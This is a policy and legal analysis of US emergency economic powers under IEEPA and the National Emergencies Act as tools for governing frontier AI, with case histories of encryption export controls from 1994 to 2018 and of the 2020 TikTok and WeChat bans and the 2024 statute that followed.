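# Emergency economic powers as a way to govern frontier AI

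## How emergency economic powers work

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws often identify these models by how much computation developers used to train them.

Emergency economic powers let a US president restrict trade, payments and technology without a new law from Congress. Most of these powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president who has declared a national emergency restrict dealings that involve foreign interests. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how presidents declare, renew and end emergencies. The two acts are the legal basis for most US sanctions, which are bans on dealing with named people, firms or countries.

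Emergency powers are attractive for AI policy because they are fast. The Congressional Research Service, comparing IEEPA with ordinary trade laws in *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs*, noted that no agency has to investigate or make findings of fact before a president acts under IEEPA. Developers release new frontier models every few months, and a bill can take longer than that to leave committee. How long an emergency measure can last depends a good deal on limits that Congress wrote into the two acts in the 1970s, after presidents had used an older statute well beyond its purpose.

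### From the Trading with the Enemy Act to IEEPA

That older statute was the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed in October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a history written for Congress, place it among 22 statutes that gave President Woodrow Wilson control over private property for the war. Its section 5(b) let the president regulate foreign exchange, exports of gold and currency, and transfers of credit or property between the United States and other countries. The section exempted credit transactions wholly inside the country and made no provision for peacetime emergencies.

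Congress removed both limits in 1933. On 6 March President Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks and cited section 5(b), although the country was at peace and most of the transactions he stopped were domestic. Three days later Congress approved his action and extended the section to domestic transactions and to any national emergency that the president declared. According to the House Committee on International Relations' *Trading With the Enemy Act* (1977), the bill was signed eight hours after it was introduced, and members voted on it before it was printed.

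Presidents later went further, and Congress tended to ratify their actions. In August 1941 Roosevelt imposed controls on consumer credit by interpreting "banking institutions" to include shops that sold durable goods on instalments. Congress also approved this. President Harry Truman declared an emergency over Korea in 1950, and his successors based embargoes against Vietnam, Cambodia and Cuba on it. In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson used the same declaration to limit American companies' investment abroad, a balance-of-payments measure with no connection to the Korean War. When President Richard Nixon put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports in 1971, his proclamation did not name the Trading with the Enemy Act, and government lawyers invoked it only after an importer sued.

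In the early 1970s, a Senate committee led by Frank Church and Charles Mathias found four national emergencies in force, the oldest dating from March 1933, and at least 470 statutes that gave the executive significant emergency powers without a time limit. Congress first responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which set procedures for new emergencies and, after a two-year delay, ended the powers that rested on the old ones. Congress exempted section 5(b) because sanctions and monetary policy depended on it, and directed the responsible committees to study it.

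The House committee's study concluded that section 5(b) had become "essentially an unlimited grant of authority". In the 1977 reform, Congress confined the Trading with the Enemy Act to declared wars and passed IEEPA to cover other national emergencies. Under IEEPA, presidents could no longer take permanent ownership of foreign property or regulate purely domestic transactions, as they could under the old act. Congress restored a narrow power of confiscation in 2001, for use during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack. President George W. Bush used it against Iraqi state assets in 2003, apparently the only time any president has done so. The 1977 reform also included a savings clause that preserved the powers presidents were already using against particular countries on 1 July 1977, and the embargo on Cuba continued under it.

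In setting out its expectations for the new law, the committee wrote that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief" and that a president should end one when the circumstances that led to it have passed.

### From threat to licence

To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president must find that an "unusual and extraordinary threat" endangers the country's security, foreign relations or economy. The threat must also come "in whole or substantial part" from abroad. The act requires a new emergency declaration for each new threat. Congress included this requirement to stop presidents from using an old emergency to address a new threat, as Johnson had done with Truman's.

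The president usually declares the emergency by executive order. He must name the statutes he intends to use, send the declaration to Congress at once and publish it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The same order normally contains the restrictions, so they can bind companies the day he signs it, without Congress's agreement. IEEPA also requires him to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", to report immediately in writing on the threat and the planned measures, and to report again every six months.

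Section 1702 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential authorities*, lists what the president may then do. The president may "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" foreign-exchange transactions, international bank transfers and the movement of currency or securities. The powers over property with a foreign interest are broader. The president may investigate, "block during the pendency of an investigation", and "regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" almost any dealing in such property, including holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting it. When property is blocked, or frozen, the owner keeps title but nobody may deal in it without permission.

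An executive order usually lacks the detail needed to run a programme, so the president normally delegates the rest to the Treasury or, for some technology measures, the Commerce Department. Officials write regulations that define the order's terms. They then designate the particular people and firms that meet the order's criteria and publish the names. Finally, they issue licences, which permit what the order would otherwise forbid. A general licence covers anyone who meets its conditions, and a specific licence goes to a single applicant. Licences give a sanctions programme much of its flexibility. In May 1971, for instance, the Treasury lifted most of the embargo on China by licensing future transactions, but left the emergency and the freeze on older Chinese assets in place.

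A breach carries a civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the government need not prove intent. Wilful violators face criminal fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The act also gives a company a defence if it is sued for breaking a contract to comply with an order. Both the penalties and the defence encourage cloud providers and payment firms to cut off a sanctioned customer quickly and resolve any questions afterwards.

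### The foreign interest and the exemptions

The longer list of verbs applies only to "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". This is separate from the requirement that the threat have a foreign source, and for frontier AI it may be the more restrictive of the two, since several of the leading developers are American. "Any interest" is broad enough to cover a Chinese laboratory's account with an American cloud company, and probably a foreign customer's contract for access to an American model. It is much harder to see how it could cover an American company that trains a model in an American data centre for its own use, and the drafters in 1977 meant to exclude purely domestic dealings. IEEPA is therefore a poor basis for a general licensing system for American developers, even if their models pose a grave danger.

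Section 1702 also bars the president from regulating or prohibiting four kinds of activity, "directly or indirectly". Two are personal communications that transfer nothing of value and transactions ordinarily incident to travel. A third is donations of articles such as food, clothing and medicine to relieve suffering, which he may stop only if he determines that they would seriously impair his ability to deal with the emergency, are a response to coercion or would endanger US forces. The fourth covers informational materials and matters most for software.

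The 1977 bill originally denied the president any power over news-gathering, but the House committee removed that provision because it assumed the Constitution protected the press well enough. In 1988 Congress added a protection to the statute, known as the Berman Amendment after Representative Howard Berman, who introduced it. The amendment exempted publications, films, photographs, tapes and "other informational materials". Congress widened the exemption in 1994, and it now covers imports and exports of "any information or informational materials", "whether commercial or otherwise, regardless of format or medium of transmission". Its examples include publications, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds, and the words "including but not limited to" mean that the list is not exhaustive.

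The exemption does not protect exports that the government controlled under two sections of an older export statute, partly for reasons of weapons proliferation and terrorism, or acts that the espionage laws forbid. Congress repealed both export sections in 2018 but left the exemption's references to them in place, so it is unclear exactly which exports are unprotected. The 1994 text also does not mention software or the trained parameters of an AI model, and it supports two readings. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, could argue that a published file of numbers is information in any format. The government could reply that a model, unlike a film, does work for the person who imports it.

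### Renewal and termination

Under the U.S. Code (2019), an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the *Federal Register* and sends it to Congress within the 90 days before that date. The notice can be a page long and needs nobody's approval. Presidents sometimes miss the deadline. An emergency over Russian weapons uranium lapsed this way in June 2012, and President Barack Obama declared a new one four days later.

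The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot undo executive action by such a "legislative veto", because anything with the force of law must pass both houses and go to the president. Congress amended the act in 1985 to comply with the ruling. The U.S. Code's *National emergencies* section now lists two ways to end an emergency, a presidential proclamation and a joint resolution that becomes law. A president who wants to keep the emergency will veto the resolution, and an override takes two-thirds of each house. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) calls that majority "effectively insurmountable".

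The record so far supports him. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Donald Trump's emergency at the southern border, which did not rest on IEEPA. He vetoed the resolution, and the override vote fell short of two-thirds, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency by statute on 10 April 2023, but President Joe Biden signed that law. As of September 2025, no emergency under the 1976 act had ended without a president's assent.

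The September 2025 edition of the history by Casey and colleagues, which has the latest Congressional Research Service figures, counts 88 national emergencies declared under the 1976 act by the first of that month, 77 of them invoking IEEPA. Fifty-one were still in force, 46 of them under IEEPA. IEEPA emergencies last more than nine years on average, with the average rising from four years for those declared in the 1980s to 12 for the 1990s and 16 for the 2000s. In a typical four-year term, presidents declare seven emergencies and end or drop three. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations as of 24 June 2026. It counts slightly differently, with 89 entries for the period in which the Congressional Research Service found 88, but the other two, on Venezuelan oil revenue and on Cuba, are certainly new.

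The first IEEPA emergency, which is also the longest-lived, concerns Iran. President Jimmy Carter declared it on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, and blocked the Iranian government's property in the same order. Every president since has renewed it. The latest notice, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), dates from 3 November 2026 and extends the emergency into its 48th year. The stated reasons are that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two governments are still carrying out their agreements of January 1981.

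The Iran case is only limited evidence, though, that emergency measures last. Carter widened his order twice in April 1980, until it covered nearly all trade with Iran, then revoked those trade bans in January 1981 as part of the settlement that freed the hostages. Since then, the 1979 emergency has mainly provided a legal basis for resolving disputes over assets, including those of the former Shah. Most later sanctions on Iran rest on a separate emergency, declared in 1995. The 1979 declaration has outlived most of the restrictions it first supported, and the number of emergencies in force is a poor guide to how many of the original measures still have any effect.

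### The courts before 2020

Three Supreme Court decisions shaped how judges treated these powers for most of IEEPA's history. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court stopped Truman from seizing the nation's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War. Truman had relied only on his constitutional powers, not on a specific statute, and he lost within two months. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion became the standard test. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. Jackson also warned that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", and Diamond sees this happening in the second Trump administration.

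IEEPA puts a president in Jackson's strongest category, and *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) showed how much power that gives. An engineering company with an unpaid claim against Iran had obtained a court order attaching Iranian assets. Under the hostage settlement, Carter cancelled all such attachments and ordered the assets transferred, and President Ronald Reagan suspended the underlying claims so that an international tribunal could hear them. The Court held that section 1702 gave the president authority for the cancellation and the transfer, relying on verbs such as "nullify" and "compel". It found no such authority for suspending the claims, but upheld the suspension because Congress had long tolerated presidents settling their citizens' claims against foreign states.

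*Regan v. Wald* (1984) concerned the programmes that Congress had carried over in 1977. In 1982 the Treasury had tightened its Cuban regulations so that most Americans could no longer pay for travel to the island. Would-be travellers argued that this spending had been lawful on 1 July 1977, the date in the savings clause, so restricting it required a new emergency under IEEPA. The Court disagreed by five votes to four. It reasoned that the government had been exercising a general power over transactions with Cuba on that date, and that licensing travel had not ended that power. The government could therefore add restrictions to an old programme without following IEEPA's stricter procedure.

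Judges were even more reluctant to ask whether an emergency was real. Diamond notes that they often treat a direct challenge to a declaration as a "political question" unfit for review. IEEPA also lets the government show classified evidence to the judge alone. Challengers could still dispute what the statute allowed, but the government had done well on that question too. In 1975 a federal appeals court upheld Nixon's import surcharge under the Trading with the Enemy Act. The Congressional Research Service (2026) observed that IEEPA has similar wording, giving a power to "regulate" imports without mentioning tariffs. But in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

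### Export controls and the Defense Production Act

Two other statutes authorise many of the swift presidential actions on technology that commentators often call emergency powers. Neither requires a declared emergency for its ordinary use. The Export Control Reform Act has been the legal basis since 2018 for export controls, which are Commerce Department rules on sending goods, software and technology to foreign places or people. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president prioritise contracts and collect industrial information for national defence.

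| | IEEPA | Export Control Reform Act | Defense Production Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | Required | Not required | Not required for most powers |
| Reach | Property and transactions with a foreign interest | Exports, and release of technology to foreign people | Contracts, production and information at US firms |
| Main agencies | Treasury, sometimes Commerce | Commerce | Several, including Defense and Commerce |
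| How it lapses | Each emergency ends yearly unless the president renews it | No expiry date | Most powers expire unless Congress extends them |

Emergency powers and ordinary statutes can overlap. A declared emergency waives some of the Defense Production Act's limits on directing investment in industry, and Diamond reports that Trump has used an energy emergency for this purpose. Export controls also relied on emergency powers for much of their history. But the legal basis of a measure still determines what a court will ask and when the measure expires. The June 2026 order that took two of Anthropic's models offline relied on ordinary statute rather than IEEPA. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) stresses that the president's executive order on AI of the same month invoked no statute, and that order could offer only a voluntary scheme.

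### Three tests of durability

A measure that governs frontier AI for years has to survive in court, and that depends mostly on its legal basis. Carter and Reagan won with IEEPA and an established practice behind them, but Truman, who had no statute, lost within weeks. Challenges to an AI measure would likely rest on the foreign-interest requirement, the Berman Amendment and the constitutional protection of speech. Declaring the emergency in stronger terms would do little to help a president overcome any of them.

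An emergency measure also has to survive a change of government or policy. A president can end it alone in a day, though one who wants to keep it can easily renew it with a yearly notice and veto attempts by Congress to end it. Trump declared an emergency over the International Criminal Court in June 2020, Biden terminated it in April 2021, and Trump declared a new one in February 2025. Companies that had to plan around the sanctions faced three policy changes in under five years.

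Finally, the measure has to keep its practical effect. Restrictions can remain in law after licences have allowed much of what they prohibit, as with China in 1971, or after their targets have found other suppliers. Restrictions on AI models are especially likely to lose their effect, because a model is a file that can be copied. A ban on supplying an open-weight model to a foreign laboratory could remain valid and in force for a decade but achieve nothing if the laboratory had downloaded a copy before the ban began.

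## Encryption software and export rules kept alive by emergency, 1994–2018

Between August 1994 and August 2018, US controls on exporting most civilian technology rested on a declared national emergency for all but nine months. Presidents relied on emergency powers because the statute behind the controls had expired and Congress could not agree on a new one, not because of a crisis abroad.

### A statute that kept expiring

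The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the executive branch require licences for "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Congress repeatedly let the Act expire, and each time the president declared an emergency under IEEPA and ordered the existing rules to continue. The United States Code's *Termination date* (2014) lists the expiry dates, extensions and stopgap orders. The final end date below comes from the law that replaced the Act.

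| Act lapsed | Congress revived or replaced it | Executive order that filled the gap | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October 1983 | 5 December 1983 | 12444 | 7 weeks |
| 30 March 1984 | 12 July 1985 | 12470 | 15 months |
| 30 September 1990 | 27 March 1993 | 12730 | 2 years 6 months |
| 30 June 1994 | 5 July 1994 | 12923 | 5 days |
| 20 August 1994 | 13 November 2000 | 12924 | 6 years 3 months |
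| 20 August 2001 | 13 August 2018 | 13222 | 17 years |

The Act's lapses add up to about 27 years, 23 of them after August 1994. Exporters were never without rules, because presidents signed each order on or before the day the Act expired.

IEEPA requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, so the presidents who issued these orders had to identify one. President Bill Clinton (1994), in *Executive Order 12924*, cited foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology "in light of the expiration" of the Export Administration Act. President George W. Bush (2001), in *Executive Order 13222*, used almost the same words. The foreign buyers were real, but their access became an emergency only because Congress had not renewed the Act in time.

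In *Message to the Congress on Continuation of Export Control Regulations*, Clinton (1994) promised to end that June's emergency order once Congress reauthorised the Export Administration Act. Congress tried several times. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*, the House passed a rewrite in 1996 that never reached a vote in the full Senate. A Senate committee approved another by 20 votes to none in 1999, but it stalled because several senators thought it would harm national security. The Senate passed a third by 85 to 14 in September 2001, but the House never passed it. One obstacle was a proposal to free "mass-market" products from control, which some members feared would release sensitive technology wholesale. The emergency orders probably made these failures easier to accept, since they kept the licensing system working without new legislation.

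Courts had already accepted the arrangement. When the export statute lapsed for nine months in the 1970s, President Gerald Ford kept the export rules in force under the Trading with the Enemy Act. Exporters who had shipped laser mirrors without a licence were convicted, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Spawr Optical Research* (1982). The court declined to consider whether the emergency was genuine and noted that Congress had tolerated and approved the practice.

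### Encryption moves to the Commerce Department

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department controlled its export as a munition, under a separate arms export statute. *Export Controls Under IEEPA*, a law review article from the 1980s, pointed out that the lapses did not affect munitions controls. Encryption therefore came under emergency authority only when Clinton moved control of its export to the Commerce Department on 15 November 1996.

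The transfer was meant to help business. A White House (1996) memorandum cited the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the importance of the encryption market to the US economy. *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Encryption Products Export Controls* (Clinton, 1996) described the transfer as an additional step under the 1994 emergency, so Clinton did not declare a new one.

The Bureau of Export Administration, then Commerce's export office, put the transfer into effect on 30 December, 45 days after the order, with *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). The rule also made it easier to export some commercial products. After a single review, companies could export mass-market programs with short keys, and products built so that an authorised party could recover the key. They could also export somewhat stronger products, with keys of up to 56 bits,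 if they committed to developing key recovery.

Posting encryption source code (the human-readable text of a program) on a website counted as an export unless the publisher took precautions to stop people abroad from downloading it, which few internet users could do. The publisher needed a licence for every destination except Canada. Officials judged each application by whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", with no more specific standard. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. Rejected applicants could appeal inside the department but not to a court. The usual exceptions for published software and fundamental research did not apply, although anyone could export the same code printed in a book.

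### Bernstein and Junger

As a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle. He built it around a one-way hash function, which the government did not control, partly to show that the line between controlled and uncontrolled software was absurd. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials classed the program as a munition, and he sued in 1995.

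After the transfer to Commerce, Bernstein added a claim that IEEPA gave the government no power over his code. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997) refused to review the president's decision to use the act, but it did examine the Commerce rules. It read "any interest" in property broadly enough to include software. It also rejected Bernstein's argument from the Berman Amendment, which protects informational materials except for exports controlled under two sections of the 1979 Act. Bernstein argued that this exception covered only items controlled in April 1994, when Congress last amended the text. The court held that it also covered items added to the control list later, so Clinton's transfer had removed encryption from the amendment's protection. The government would have more trouble applying this reasoning to AI models now that Congress has repealed both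 sections.

Bernstein won on First Amendment (free speech) grounds. The district court found the licence rule an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and barred its enforcement, though the order was on hold during the appeal. On 6 May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that code does not lose protection just because a computer can also run it. The scheme failed the tests for licensing speech because it gave officials unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no judicial review. The panel also found that some cryptographers had begun to censor themselves for fear of harming future licence applications, although the government's stated targets were hostile states,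 terrorists and drug smugglers.

The majority called its holding narrow. It did not say that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer executes. That omission matters for open-weight models, whose parameters are also long lists of numbers that nobody reads as text. The government did not argue that publishing Snuffle would immediately harm national security, which can justify a prior restraint in rare cases. Judge T.G. Nelson, dissenting, thought exporting encryption code was mostly conduct, because most recipients want the program for what it does. He would still have let Bernstein argue that the rule was unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work.

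The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, which is therefore not a binding precedent (*Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). Commerce then relaxed its rules, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back without deciding it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, and lost in the district court in 2003.

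Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed export licences. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it included controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (1998), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio sided with the government, comparing source code to the circuitry in a telephone. It also held that it had no jurisdiction over Junger's claim that the president had exceeded his powers under IEEPA.

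On 4 April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed the speech ruling in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts consider what the code can do at a later stage, when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech but said the record did not settle whether it did here. They sent the case back for the lower court to consider the relaxed rules. The government can therefore still control the export of source code, provided it can prove a real harm that the control would reduce.

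In both cases the government changed the rules before an appeals court could issue a final ruling. Camp's *Code as Speech* reports that a third challenge, *Karn v. Department of State*, also went back to a lower court after the law changed. Officials who can rewrite a rule in weeks can drop the part they are likely to lose in court and keep the underlying power.

### The relaxation of 2000

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), published on 14 January, allowed exports of any encryption product to individuals, companies and other non-government users. It also allowed exports of retail products to governments. The general licence requirement stayed in the regulations, but the new exceptions removed much of its effect.

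Court rulings account for only part of this. When the bureau issued the rule, the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion and the Ohio court had ruled for the government, so no appeals judgment required a change. The bureau also freed finished commercial products, although no appeals court had held that object code was speech. Litigation better explains the looser treatment of source code, and perhaps the timing. A week after the panel ruling, FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) predicted that the ruling, if it survived, would force the administration to rethink its whole approach. The government therefore had good reason to avoid a final decision in the case.

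Industry pressure fits the commercial side of the change more closely. Clinton had cited the encryption market in 1996, before any court struck down the controls. The district court in Bernstein's case noted that billions of dollars in exports might be at stake, and the National Association of Manufacturers and a coalition of Silicon Valley software companies were among those that filed briefs in the appeal. The Bureau of Export Administration (1998) amended the encryption rule in September and December 1998, months before the Ninth Circuit ruled.

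The availability of similar products abroad had little legal force. The 1979 Act generally required Commerce to lift national security controls on such products, but it let the president override that result. In the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), Clinton determined that encryption exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed. The Ohio court agreed that the government still had an interest in limiting further distribution. But foreign availability strengthened the commercial case for loosening the controls, because a licence rule that foreign competitors did not face could cost American firms sales without denying anyone encryption. Commercial pressure, backed by foreign competition, was probably the main reason controls on the products were loosened, while the lawsuits did more for academic publishers.

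### The Export Control Reform Act

The Congressional Research Service found that many supporters of reform, whether they wanted looser or tighter export controls, thought relying on IEEPA's emergency authority limited how the controls could be administered and invited legal challenges. Members of Congress introduced several bills to restore or expand enforcement powers. By 2018, a House bill was intended to take export controls out of emergency jurisdiction and give Congress more oversight, according to FreightWaves' *House committee clears export control bill*.

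Those complaints were old and had not been enough to pass a law, but concern had since grown about foreign investors and joint ventures acquiring American technology. Crowell & Moring's *Plugging the "Gaps" on Transfers of U.S. Sensitive Emerging Technology* (2018) links the new Export Control Reform Act to a companion statute on foreign investment. Congress put both in the annual defence bill, which became law on 13 August 2018, and told Commerce to set up a process for identifying emerging technologies that needed control. Hogan Lovells (2018) quoted the Senate sponsor, John Cornyn, on joint ventures and stronger enforcement. The new export law repealed most of the 1979 Act and gave the existing regulations a permanent basis, which the government later used to control AI models.

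The emergency continued after the new Act became law on 13 August 2018. Five days earlier, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2018) had renewed it for another year on the ground that Congress had not renewed the old Act. Later notices, including the White House's *Notice on the Continuation Of The National Emergency* (2022), extended it to carry out a few sanctions provisions that had survived the repeal.

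### Old rules under emergency authority

These 23 years are good evidence that an emergency regime can run a technology licensing system for a long time. Four presidents from both parties renewed the regime yearly, and judges would not question the emergency itself. The regime also became routine, and in the 2008 financial year Commerce reviewed 21,213 licence applications and denied 177.

But presidents were maintaining a system Congress had already designed. Congress had authorised peacetime export controls since 1949, and the 1979 Act set out the grounds for control, the control list and the licensing procedure. Companies knew the rules and Commerce had the staff to apply them. Judges in both *Spawr* and the Ohio case also relied on Congress's acceptance of the practice. A president who used IEEPA to create a licensing system for frontier AI would have no comparable record to cite, and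 would have to create the standards and procedures during the emergency.

Encryption controls were the closest thing to a new use of the emergency power in these years, but even then Clinton was moving an existing control from one department to another. The strict version of the Commerce rule lasted just over three years, from 30 December 1996 to 14 January 2000.

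## TikTok and WeChat: emergency bans and the statute that replaced them

In August 2020 President Donald Trump used IEEPA against the Chinese phone apps TikTok and WeChat. Federal judges blocked every restriction before it took effect. In 2024 Congress passed a law against TikTok for much the same reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld it. No other case comes as close to a controlled comparison between an emergency order and a statute. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 law let TikTok stay if its Chinese owner sold it, and the 2020 bans contained no such provision.

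### The August 2020 orders

On 6 August 2020, Trump signed separate executive orders against TikTok and WeChat. TikTok, a video-sharing app then owned by ByteDance of Beijing, had more than 100 million American users. WeChat, a messaging, social media and payments app from Tencent of Shenzhen, had about 19 million regular users in the United States. In *Addressing the Threat Posed by TikTok* (Executive Order 13942; Trump, 2020), Trump argued that the Chinese Communist Party might use the app's data to track federal employees and gather material for blackmail, and might use the app itself for censorship and disinformation. He made nearly the same case against WeChat in *Executive Order on Addressing the Threat Posed by WeChat* (No. 13943).

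Trump based his orders against TikTok and WeChat on an existing emergency from May 2019, instead of declaring a new one. That emergency concerned foreign adversaries' role in supplying US information and communications technology. The orders gave Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross 45 days to decide which transactions they banned.

Ross issued his lists on 18 September. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Identification of Prohibited Transactions To Implement Executive Order 13942* (2020) barred American companies from five kinds of dealing:

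- distributing or updating TikTok through an app store
- hosting it
- speeding up delivery of its content
- carrying its internet traffic under direct contracts
- using its code or functions in other software

The department's WeChat list, *Identification of Prohibited Transactions to Implement Executive Order 13943* (2020), covered the same services and added payments through the app. Formally, both lists applied only to dealings between businesses, and users could still exchange messages. But Ross said publicly that WeChat would shut down in the United States "for all practical purposes".

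The WeChat bans were due to start on 20 September. Ross moved TikTok's app-store ban to 27 September and set the other four TikTok bans for 12 November, to leave time for a sale. Trump (2020) had separately ordered ByteDance on 14 August to give up TikTok's US operations. That order was based on the law on foreign investment, which does not depend on a declared emergency. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies, was negotiating the terms of the sale.

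### The WeChat injunction

WeChat users sued first and won a preliminary injunction, which pauses a measure while a case continues, mainly on free speech grounds. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted the injunction nationwide on 19 September, the day before the ban. Courts in that circuit can grant an injunction without finding that the challengers will probably win, if their claim raises "serious questions" and the hardship falls sharply on their side. Beeler found only that the First Amendment claim met this lower standard.

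Beeler reasoned that China blocks most Western alternatives to WeChat, and that many Chinese-speaking Americans with limited English had no other practical way to reach family, customers or services. One plaintiff, Elaine Peng, ran a mental health charity that stored client records in the app and had a WeChat group of 420 members, many of them elderly. Beeler found that the government had shown that China posed a serious threat in general, but had offered "scant little evidence" that banning WeChat for everyone would address it. She pointed to narrower options, such as keeping the app off government devices. She concluded that the bans probably restricted far more speech than necessary, even under the more lenient test for rules that do not target content.

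The users' IEEPA argument, which relied on the exemption for personal communications, was less successful. Beeler could not conclude on the evidence before her that withdrawing technical support from an app amounted to prohibiting such communications. She did not consider the Berman Amendment, the exemption for informational materials that decided the TikTok cases.

### The TikTok injunctions

TikTok and ByteDance sued, and on 27 September Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app-store ban hours before it was due to begin. His opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020) relied entirely on IEEPA. He found that a ban on the businesses supporting TikTok would at least "indirectly" regulate informational materials and personal communications, which IEEPA exempts. The videos, photographs and art on the app matched examples listed in the Berman Amendment.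 Nichols compared TikTok to a news wire, which is also on that list and could also help a foreign adversary spread falsehoods.

The government objected that this reading would leave foreign data companies beyond the reach of IEEPA. Nichols thought there was "something to this argument" but found no support for it in the text. He also rejected a claim that the exemption did not protect TikTok posts because they fell under the espionage laws. He did not rule on the First Amendment, though he noted that the companies had raised serious questions. Lawfare observed that he had ruled against this use of IEEPA based on the statute's terms, without second-guessing the security threat.

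Three people who made their living on TikTok, including the comedian Douglas Marland, brought the other case, *Marland v. Trump* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Judge Wendy Beetlestone refused them an emergency order in September, but on 30 October she blocked the November bans nationwide on the Berman Amendment alone. She reasoned that she could not limit the relief to three people, because hosting companies support the whole app and cannot serve only the plaintiffs and their followers. She did not decide whether Trump needed a new emergency declaration to deal with TikTok, as the plaintiffs had also argued.

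On 7 December, Nichols extended his injunction to all five bans. In his second opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), he added a ground from the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to make decisions rationally. Ross had not considered making the bans depend on the sale falling through, even though his own memorandum named a complete sale as the way to remove the risk. Government lawyers conceded that the November bans would have taken effect even if ByteDance had completed the sale.

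The two judges agreed on the result but used different tests for "indirectly". Beetlestone looked at a measure's effect. She wrote that Congress added the word in 1988 because the government had been defending such restrictions as side effects of ordinary trade sanctions, so the intended target did not matter. Nichols looked at the goals officials recorded when they made the decision. He suggested that the government might lawfully close a newspaper for smuggling drugs, but not to stop Russian propaganda, even if it did so by cutting off the newspaper's paper and ink. Trump and Ross had written that they wanted to stop propaganda and keep Americans' text, images and video from flowing to China, so the ban failed his test. Under that test, a president who recorded a different purpose might succeed with a similar ban.

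No appeals court settled the disagreement. President Joe Biden took office while the government's appeals were pending, and on 9 June 2021 he revoked both orders, along with a January 2021 order against other Chinese apps. *Protecting Americans' Sensitive Data From Foreign Adversaries* (Biden, 2021), Executive Order 14034, kept the 2019 emergency but required Commerce to assess foreign-controlled apps individually, considering who controlled an app, how sensitive its data was and whether outsiders could verify its safeguards. *Rescission of Identification of Prohibited Transactions With Respect to TikTok and WeChat* (2021) records that Commerce withdrew both lists of prohibited transactions. The orders had lasted ten months and never stopped any downloads. They did cause some harm, since TikTok gave Nichols unchallenged evidence that the uncertainty alone had driven creators and their fans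 to other platforms. Biden did not revoke the August 2020 divestment order.

### The 2024 statute

Congress acted quickly once it had a bill, after the executive had failed for nearly four years to resolve the problem by other means. Members introduced the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act on 5 March 2024, the House passed it eight days later, and Biden signed it on 24 April as part of a package of foreign aid. The process took fifty days, not much longer than the 45 days that Trump's orders gave Commerce to write its lists. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 118-417* compared the bill to the limits on foreign ownership of broadcasters, which go back more than a century.

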